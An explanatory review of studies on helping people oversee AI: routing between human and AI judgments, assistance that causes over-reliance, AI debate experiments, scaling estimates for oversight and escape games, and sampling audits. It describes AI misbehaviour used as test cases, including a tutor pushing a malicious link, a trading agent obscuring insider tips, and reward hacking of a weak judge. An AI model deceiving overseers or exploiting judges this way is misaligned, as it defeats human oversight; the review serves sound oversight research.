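An AI assistant can raise people's overall accuracy at checking AI output while making them worse at catching the assistant's own mistakes. Shi and colleagues found this in October 2026, in the largest of three linked studies. Paid online workers judged, for example, whether an AI's statement was true or its behaviour deceptive. AI developers use judgments like these to train and monitor their systems, so checkers who repeat an AI's errors could end up rewarding those errors.

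The disappointing results of 2026 come from researchers who hope that using AI to help people oversee AI will succeed. Rishub Jain co-led the first study at Google DeepMind, where he, Bridgers and colleagues had set out the case for this approach. He then led the other two. The researchers behind this work have since founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that develops combinations of human and AI judgment, with an initial grant of $11 million.

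All three studies tested rules for deciding when to use a person's answer and when to use the AI's. They also tested assistance, in which the person sees something from the AI before answering.

### Showing evidence or verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

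The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of online workers judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the workers' vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting the workers decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI gave alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably overstates the gain a little, but a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

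They then tested what to show people on the uncertain sentences. One group of workers had no help, and nine other groups saw different parts of the AI's output. Three of the ten groups illustrate the trade-off:

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
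| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other published averages.) Reasoning and verdicts helped people a great deal when the AI was right, but this group lost most of that gain by following the AI when it was wrong, despite several warnings that the material could be misleading. A bonus for high accuracy didn't stop the over-reliance either.

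Showing people search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A good quotation may still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The result supports Miller's idea of a tool that supplies evidence and leaves the answer to the user. But this was the only one of the nine displays that clearly improved overall accuracy, and when nine are tested, one might do so partly by luck.

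Routing the uncertain sentences to people who saw this evidence gave the study's highest accuracy, 91.3%. Routing them to unaided people gave 89.3%, but the comparison is not quite fair because workers could take part in more than one round, so some had already practised. In a later round, individual workers without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing then reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence, so the evidence seems to have added little once workers had practised. Showing practised workers everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

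### Candidate answers and subtasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains would appear across a wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required reading a long story or researching facts on the web, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. About 420 online workers and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered the questions. The researchers dropped 300 questions that the AI answered almost perfectly and used some of the rest to fit their routing rules. On the remaining 952, a majority vote of workers was right 49.9% of the time and the AI was right 68.9% of the time.

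Shi and colleagues used 3,957 questions from eight sources, chosen for their relevance to overseeing AI. In one set, workers judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, and in another, whether an AI's final message was deceptive. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 workers, with three workers on each question in each condition. Without assistance, the workers' combined answer was right 62.5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time. A perfect router, which always picks the correct answer when either the workers or the AI gave it, would have reached 78.0%.

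Both studies tried two kinds of assistance. In top-N assistance, the AI lists its N most likely answers with a short reason for each, and the person chooses one or gives a different answer. Xu and colleagues showed two answers. Shi and colleagues showed up to three, in random order and without the AI's confidence, so that people couldn't see which one it ranked highest. The hope is that when the AI's top answer is wrong, a person will recognise the right one elsewhere in the list.

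Subtask delegation gives people only the parts of a question that the AI finds difficult:

1. The AI divides the question into smaller ones.
2. It answers each of these and estimates its confidence. GPT-5-mini simply stated a figure, while the later study had the AI answer several times and measured how often the answers agreed.
3. The person sees the confident answers already filled in and can change them. She has to answer the others herself.
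4. The AI combines all the answers into a final one. In the later version, it can first divide unresolved parts again, and the person reviews the final answer.

Subtask delegation works best when a question consists of separate lookups. On 20 web-research questions that GPT-5-mini was least confident about, people using subtask delegation were right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people without it and 30% for the AI. But the method failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the same test. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten questions about topics such as weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, but none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

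Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the AI explained how each subtask related to the overall question. People could still go wrong by starting from a bad part of the answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain musician and 60 years after a certain producer, without naming either. The AI had identified the right director, but the method showed people its answers to the subtasks and not its conclusion. Three workers each started from a different subtask answer, and each chose a different wrong director.

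### Fewer of the AI's errors caught

On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, top-two assistance raised individual workers' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly, on which workers gained 17.4 points. On questions it had answered wrongly, they gained 5.3 points, a gain that could be due to chance, and still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time.

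In the larger study, people with assistance did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong:

| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Top-three candidates from Sonnet, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Top-three candidates, questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtask delegation with Gemini 3 Flash, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtask delegation, questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

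On questions the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks. People who delegated subtasks did modestly better on average than both unaided people and Gemini, which was right about 63.4% of the time, but they corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. The published figures imply that the opportunity, the share of questions where only the people are right, fell from 13.2% to about 8% with subtasks, and from 12.7% to about 7% with candidate answers from Sonnet.

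One question was whether an AI trading agent's report to its manager was deceptive. The agent had bought shares after receiving insider tips. The answer key had "no", because the agent mentioned the tips in the report and said it had considered them. Three unaided workers also answered "no". Three others saw Sonnet's candidate answers, which included "yes" because the agent tried to obscure the real basis for the trade, and "no" because it disclosed part of that basis. All three chose "yes", but they were less confident on average than the unaided workers.

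Offering alternatives gave less protection than the researchers had hoped. On the deception questions where Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet preferred, but they could read its reasons, and the reasons for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive. In subtask delegation, the AI often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, it answered 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of supplying what it lacked.

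The loss matters most when a missed error is dangerous. People's accuracy on detailed household plans that were unsafe fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans improved. A developer who wanted to stop a robot from doing harm might reasonably prefer the unaided checkers, even if they refused more harmless requests.

These comparisons don't prove that assistance caused the whole decline. The researchers recruited workers for each condition in separate studies and have no record of assigning them at random. The assistants also couldn't search the web, whereas the versions of Sonnet and Gemini that supplied the AI-alone scores could on the factual questions. Top-three assistance lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of web-research questions, but poor candidates may have contributed as much as misplaced trust. Each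 kind of assistance used a different model, so the study can't show which kind is better. The direction of the effect is still much more certain than its size, because accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong fell by about 15 points with both kinds, and Jain's team had already seen a similar decline in people who read an AI's reasoning and verdicts.

### Why routing recovered so little

A second AI could not easily replace the corrections that unaided people could offer. On seven of the eight sets of questions, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. A perfect router would also have done better choosing between people and either AI than choosing between the two AIs, but a real router has to find people's corrections without knowing the right answers.

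In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on 85 of the 952 test questions (8.9%), while the AI was right and people wrong on 266. A routing rule that used the confidence of both people and the AI sent 9 of the 85 to people. Judging by the published counts, it also replaced five correct AI answers with wrong ones. The net gain of four questions raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference far too small to rule out chance.

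The other 76 corrections were lost because GPT-5-mini was fairly confident in its wrong answers to those questions, at 70% on average. Involving people at higher levels of AI confidence would have sent them many questions that the AI had answered correctly. Even the best confidence cut-off, chosen with hindsight, would have reached only 69.5%, while a perfect router would have reached 77.8%.

GPT-5-mini's confidence was least useful on the deception transcripts, where people could help most. These transcripts made up 19% of the test questions but a third of those that only people got right. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers to them as in its right ones, which recalibration can't fix.

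Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, calibration method and human group. For each, they reported the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which favors routing. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the people and the AI. With all the test questions pooled, the best rules for Sonnet and unaided people beat Sonnet alone by about 0.9 points, compared with about 12 for a perfect router.

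One difficulty is that an AI that repeats the same mistake looks confident. In one test, Sonnet answered each question five times, and its confidence was measured by how often the answers agreed. On 39 of the unsafe household tasks, all five answers were wrong in the same way and the people were right, but the rule kept Sonnet's answer. A different rule used people's answers on 83 more questions, which corrected 17 errors but introduced 16. With Gemini, the same method never chose people's answers, so it missed all 418 corrections they could have made.

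The researchers also tried routing questions by subject. In the earlier study, people had been good at spotting social manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing a user into finding a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats, such as suspicious links. People also did well on facts they could find with one search, and the AI did well on questions that required a chain of facts. Shi and colleagues put patterns like these into instructions for another AI, which read each question and decided whether a person or the AI should answer it. Across the eight sets of questions, this router averaged about one point below the AI alone. Some of the earlier patterns were based on very few examples, and they didn't carry over well to new questions.

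Assistance can make the router's task harder. A router already uses the AI's answer for most questions, so it gains little when assistance makes people agree with the AI's correct answers, but it loses the corrections that assistance stops people from making. People using subtask delegation were also more confident than unaided people, and the router chose their answers more often. Routing between Gemini and people using subtask delegation was half a point less accurate than routing between Gemini and unaided people, though the difference could be due to chance.

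### Why the first result did not carry over

The three studies differed both in how far the AI was ahead and in how much routing gained:

| | Fact-checking, 2025 | Mixed tasks, May 2026 | Oversight tasks, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, combined answer | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Gain from routing over AI alone | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | about 0.9 points at best |

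The fact-checking study differed in having a group of sentences that the AI could identify as doubtful and on which workers beat it by about 11 points. On the 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, a majority vote of unaided workers was right 35.2% of the time, slightly less often than the AI, and many of these questions were hard for everyone. The size of the AI's lead does not explain the pattern, since it was smallest in the last study, where people and Sonnet were almost equally accurate and a router had the most room to improve on both.

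Fact-checking was also a single task, and the researchers had trained the AI for it. When tasks vary, the right decision can be opposite even if the AI is equally unsure. Shi and colleagues looked at questions where Sonnet's five answers were split. When Sonnet and people disagreed on questions about cultures, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right 17 times and people 11. Always sending split answers to people would therefore help with the cultural questions and do harm with the puzzles. An organisation could fit a separate rule for each task, but it would need enough questions with known answers to fit the rule and another set to test it.

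Neither of the later studies tested the finding about evidence, because neither showed people search results and quotations without answers. Top-N assistance shows candidate verdicts with reasons, which is closer to the displays that caused over-reliance in 2025. Shi and colleagues suggest trying evidence without verdicts, and asking for people's answers before showing advice. Evidence without verdicts might preserve more human corrections on the harder tasks, although the fact-checkers needed it less with practice.

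Specialists might also do better than the online workers in these studies. A chemist could notice an error in the AI's answer to a graduate-level question that most workers couldn't check. But she would probably also answer more of the questions the AI gets right, so the opportunity to correct the AI might grow more slowly than her accuracy. The comparison between people and AI is also imperfect, because Xu and colleagues let their workers use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Some of the "unaided" answers may therefore have had AI help.

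The choice of questions makes people look more useful than they would be in many real checking jobs. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which an AI scored below 70% in screening, and they rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the AI was right 95.8% of the time. The mixed-task study dropped 300 questions. GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of the portion of these set aside for testing, so a perfect router could have added at most 1.7 points. Both 2026 studies also used smaller models than the best their makers offered, and a stronger model would probably leave fewer errors for people to find.

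Some of the apparent errors may not have been errors. When Shi and colleagues read through the questions on which assistance had changed people's answers most, they found a transcript in which the AI had correctly described data theft by the agent and called its behaviour suspicious. The answer key treated the transcript as innocent, so workers who agreed with the AI counted as over-relying on it. The key seems to have recorded whether the agent's hidden task succeeded rather than whether the agent behaved suspiciously.

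## Experiments with people judging arguments between AIs

In several experiments, people judged more accurately after reading a debate between two AIs than after hearing from a single AI that might be defending a wrong answer. There is much less evidence on how debate compares with simply accepting the answer of an AI that is usually right. In the rating studies, people had help from one AI at a time, and its reasons often led them to repeat its mistakes. Debate adds a second AI that tries to expose those mistakes.

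### Debate, consultancy and critique

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AIs defend opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The proposal relies on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, because the opponent can point to a single bad step for the judge to check.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. A critique is simpler than a full debate, because one AI gives an answer, another says what is wrong with it, and the judge decides whether to accept the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that AI-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems.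 Earlier research also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise.

Many debate experiments use a story that the judge cannot read. Suppose the question is why Ines sells her lighthouse. One AI says she needs money for her brother's treatment, and the other says she is lonely. Both have read the story, but the judge sees only what they quote. The second AI quotes Ines complaining that she has not heard another voice since March, which makes loneliness look like the right answer. The first then quotes her telling the buyer that she would stay another winter if her brother's hospital could wait for its money. The second replies that the hospital is only an excuse, but cannot find a quotation to support this. The judge can now reasonably choose the first answer after reading only two sentences of the story.

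In a consultancy, an AI defending loneliness as the answer would have quoted the complaint and left out the hospital. The judge could have asked about money, but only if she thought of it herself, and the AI would have chosen what to quote in reply.

### The first experiments with human judges

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues let non-experts chat with an AI model while they answered difficult multiple-choice questions, some testing factual knowledge and some about long texts. No second model argued against it. People using the model did better than the model alone or people without it, and the researchers suggested that questioning the model closely had helped.

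*Confirmation bias* reanalyses their data and offers a simpler explanation. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded mainly by using their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. But if the simpler explanation is right, the advantage will disappear as models come to know nearly everything their users know.

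In two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not clearly help people answer questions about a story. Longer debates worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Judges who could not read the story were right in 84% of debates between two people, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which one person argued for one answer. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

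When GPT-4 argued, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, so debate had no detectable advantage. GPT-4 was worse than people at responding to its opponent's points. It was also poor at defending wrong answers, which made a dishonest AI consultant easier to catch than a dishonest human one.

AI debaters did much better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Again only the debaters could read the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one, according to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). More persuasive debaters helped judges find the truth, but a stronger lone consultant made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether or not it was right.

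Debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants defended the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed them would have been right half the time. The published figures imply that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer. If consultants defended the right answer in 90% of cases and judges behaved the same way, judges would be right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than after a debate. They would be right 90% of the time if they always believed the consultant.

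The arithmetic for overriding an AI also applies to a judge's verdict. A judge who is right after 84% of debates has odds of about 5 to 1 of being right, which is too low to justify overruling an AI whose odds are 9 to 1. The better half of Michael and colleagues' judges were right in at least 90% of the debates between people, so some of them might have matched such an AI. The case for debate is stronger when nobody can rely on the AI's record, for instance because the AI may be misaligned and choose when to mislead.

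### What a hidden story can test

When a story is hidden from the judge, the AI has more information than the judge but doesn't need to reason better, since anyone who sees the line about the hospital can understand it. With an AI whose reasoning is superhuman, the judge might have all the relevant facts and still be unable to follow the argument. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage in these experiments shrinks when the judge can read the story, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence.

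The results are therefore most relevant to a doctor who has no time to read a patient's 2,000-page record. If one AI leaves out an important test result, the other can show her the page. The results are much less relevant to a genetic analysis in which she could not assess the disputed step even if she read everything. In that case, a dishonest AI could also win with a persuasive argument that is too complicated for her to evaluate, which is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

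Two more recent studies used questions about the real world instead of a hidden story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, on scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. For example, people had to choose between two statements about US policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, even if they thought such aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, with three turns each of up to 100 words.

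| Human judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people arguing | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI arguing | 80% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, before and after | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, before and after | 51.3% to 48.8% | 41.3% to 57.6% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, consultancy lowered the accuracy of judges who held mainstream views from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant disagreed with them.

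The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is too large to be due to chance, but the final score is low. The percentages correspond to about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing between two statements. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The debate group started about ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

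Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate and weighted their votes by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

The debate helped people correct themselves, but asking an AI directly would have been far more accurate. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the weaker models the researchers also tested as judges, chose the right statement 92.9% of the time before it saw any debate. The comparison puts the people at a disadvantage, because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the subject.

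### Overseers who already know the AI's answer

In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the AI would give if asked directly. Real overseers often will know, and may expect that answer to be right. *Confirmation bias* tests this situation in two experiments where people knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its answers were right 75% of the time. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers.

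In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to the AI for about seven minutes per question, and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the AI's 75%. Half had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, similar to a one-round debate. This half ended at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they were clearly more accurate when the AI was wrong, and generally less inclined to move towards its answer.

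The researchers read the 72 conversations after which people answered correctly even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. People might find no contradictions in an AI that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving them.

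The second experiment gave people far more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks, saw GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so the list didn't help. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

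Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened among those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have grown more confident each time they confirmed one. A doctor could easily make the same error after looking up five facts in a mistaken diagnosis and finding four correct.

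Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others did worse than nearly everyone. With only ten people, these scores may reflect who happened to take part, but they fit the case for letting an overseer investigate before she sees the AI's answer.

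### When a model replaces the human judge

Much of the later research uses a weaker AI model as the judge. Models are cheaper than people and can judge thousands of debates, but they have different weaknesses. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Results from model judges are therefore weak evidence about how people would do.

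They can still show how oversight might change as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or see through a "Houdini". They measured skill with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about one point in eleven games. Skill at a particular game can rise faster or slower than general ability, so they fitted separate lines relating game skill to general ability for Guards and Houdinis.

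From these lines they estimated the success of a chain of oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every check has to succeed. Two checks that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 64% of the time. For a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimates with the best number of steps were:

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
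|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the others. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens. A more encouraging result came from a set of questions about common misconceptions, where stronger judges were more accurate and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. But the questions stayed equally difficult throughout, and *Confirmation bias* points out that stronger judges may have known more of the answers already.

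Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate could help a weak model decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward in training. One model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers.

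In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing from the critic, treating the objection as evidence in itself. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique. This pattern is only a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings, but it would be worth testing on people. If a critic says a program fails when a list is empty, a reviewer can test that claim instead of having to trust the critic, as she would if it only called the program unreliable.

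### Training an AI to win approval

A judge's mistakes can do more harm when developers use the verdicts to train the AI. If a judge favors long, confident answers, training will produce more of them whether or not they are right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. As training went on, the judge approved more of the answers, but fewer were correct.

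Adding a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded answers that were actually correct. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every case, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

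Training an AI on people's approval can cause the same problem. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually wrong answers. If an AI is trained this way, its remaining errors may increasingly be ones that its reviewers miss.

### A guarantee that allows for human mistakes

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) try to limit the influence of persuasive arguments. An interactive proof is an idea from computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier tests it with questions. The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, but in this paper the verifier is a person who sometimes does.

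Suppose an AI says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions must not overlap, and picks one at random to check against the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correct check exposes the problem with a probability of at least 1/J, whatever the AI says. The guarantee then works as follows:

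1. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. For the schedule, q = 1 − 1/J.
2. Let c be the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. Allowing for mistakes, a false claim passes with a probability of at most r = 1 − c(1 − q).
3. The evidence starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/r, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection.
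4. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that she is willing to take. For a 5% risk, the evidence has to reach 20. If she runs out of time first, she rejects the claim.

If the claim is false, the evidence is multiplied by 1/r with a probability of at most r and otherwise drops to zero, so it does not grow on average. Because it also starts at 1 and cannot be negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds even if the AI adapts its replies to everything the person has asked.

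A true claim also has to survive every check. If the AI gives an adequate reply with a probability of at least a, a true claim that needs n checks is accepted with a probability of at least (a × c)ⁿ. Human mistakes therefore hurt twice, since each passed check counts for less and each check may wrongly reject a true claim. The table applies these formulas to a check that catches at least half of false claims, with a 5% risk and an AI that always replies adequately:

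| Chance that the person checks correctly | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |

Several small checks can still protect better against accepting a wrong answer than one big check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. If a person multiplies the tables directly and is right 93.8% of the time, the risk of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2%. Five easier random checks lower that limit to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. The human error rates are assumptions.

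The method is much less practical when each check covers only a small part of the claim. If a schedule has 100 requirements and a person checks correctly 90% of the time, the schedule would have to pass 332 random checks to reach the 5% target. Going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker. Many important questions, such as which treatment suits a patient best, have no complete list of requirements to sample from.

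Measuring c is also difficult. An experiment might show that people do a check correctly 95% of the time on average, but the guarantee needs a minimum accuracy that holds for the particular person judging, even when she is tired or the AI presents accurate records confusingly. Nobody has yet tested the method with people.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a stronger one, though without the prescribed checks or the evidence rule. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted unchanged 15% of the stronger model's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones.

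## Sampling audits: the statistics and the programmes that use them

A person who would make an AI less accurate by overruling it can still measure how often it is wrong. In a sampling audit, people check a fraction of automated decisions, usually after they have taken effect, to estimate the error rate and look for faults. If an auditor objects to a sound decision, somebody has to review the file again, whereas in medicine, a reviewer with a veto who makes the same mistake may cause a patient to get the wrong treatment.

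### How many checks are enough

Suppose a hospital lets DocBot issue treatment plans by itself, and a doctor checks a random 300 of them and finds no errors. If 1% of all plans were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after n random checks without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

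| Random checks, none finding an error | Error rate is below | Chance that the sample contains an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

The limit depends on the number of checks and hardly on the number of decisions. The doctor learns about as much from checking three hundred plans out of ten million as from checking three hundred out of ten thousand. A rule such as "check 5% of cases" therefore creates far more work than necessary in a huge programme and provides very little information in a small one.

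If one check finds an error, she needs about 473 checks instead of 300 to put the rate below 1%. Estimating a rate is harder than ruling out a high one. Three errors in 300 checks give an estimated rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. She also has to fix the number of checks in advance, because if she carries on until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

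### Rare errors that do serious harm

Suppose a faulty software update makes DocBot overlook a dangerous drug interaction in one plan out of 10,000. A hospital that issues 100,000 plans a year will endanger ten patients, and an auditor who checks 3,000 plans will probably see none of the errors. She will correctly report a low error rate, and the fault will remain.

She can do better by checking more of the cases where a serious error is more likely. Suppose 30 of the 100,000 plans contain a dangerous error, and 20 of those are among the 2,000 patients who are over eighty and take several drugs. With 1,000 checks spread evenly over all patients, she has a 26% chance of seeing at least one error. If she instead checks 500 plans from that group and 500 from everyone else, she can expect to find about five errors, and the chance of finding none is well under 1%.

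Dividing five errors by 1,000 checks would give a rate of 0.5%, about 17 times the true rate, because half her checks were in the elderly group, where errors were more common. To correct for this, she weights each checked plan by the number of plans it represents. A checked plan in the elderly group represents 2,000 / 500 = 4 plans, and one from the rest represents 98,000 / 500 = 196. Five errors in the first group and none in the second give an estimate of 5 × 4 + 0 × 196 = 20 dangerous errors in 100,000 plans.

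The true number is 30. Her 500 checks outside the elderly group will usually miss all ten of the other errors, but about one audit in twenty will include one of them, which adds 196 to the estimate. The reweighted estimate is right on average over many audits, but it can be well off in any one of them.

The method also requires every case to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. An auditor who never opens the "safe" files can't estimate the overall rate, and she won't find faults in a group that nobody thought to worry about. Sampling only the cases where the AI reports low confidence carries the same risk, since GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet were often confident when they were wrong. Some checks therefore have to stay random.

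### Correcting a large set of AI labels

A small sample checked by people can also correct an AI's count. Suppose an AI sorts a million messages from patients and marks 12% as urgent. Doctors then read a random 1,000 of the million. The AI marked 12.5% of this sample as urgent and the doctors mark 10.5%, so the AI overstated the share by 2 points. Subtracting those 2 points from the AI's 12% gives a corrected figure of 10%.

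Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues described the general method in *Science* in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Write f for the AI's label and y for the human one. The estimate is then

(average of f over all cases) − (average of f − y over the human sample).

Using the AI makes the estimate more precise. The doctors' 1,000 labels alone would give 10.5%, with a margin of about 1.9 points either way. If the doctors and the AI disagree about 40 of the 1,000 messages, the margin on the corrected figure is only 1.2 points, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from those disagreements. Matching that margin without the AI would take about 2,400 human labels. The advantage shrinks as the AI gets worse. In this example, if the two disagreed about much more than 9% of the messages, the simple formula would give a wider margin than the doctors' labels alone.

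The method corrects the total without showing which of the million messages have the wrong label, so an urgent message that the AI overlooked stays at the bottom of the queue. It also treats the doctors' labels as the truth. If the AI was right about most of the 40 disputed messages, the correction makes the estimate worse.

### Auditors who make mistakes

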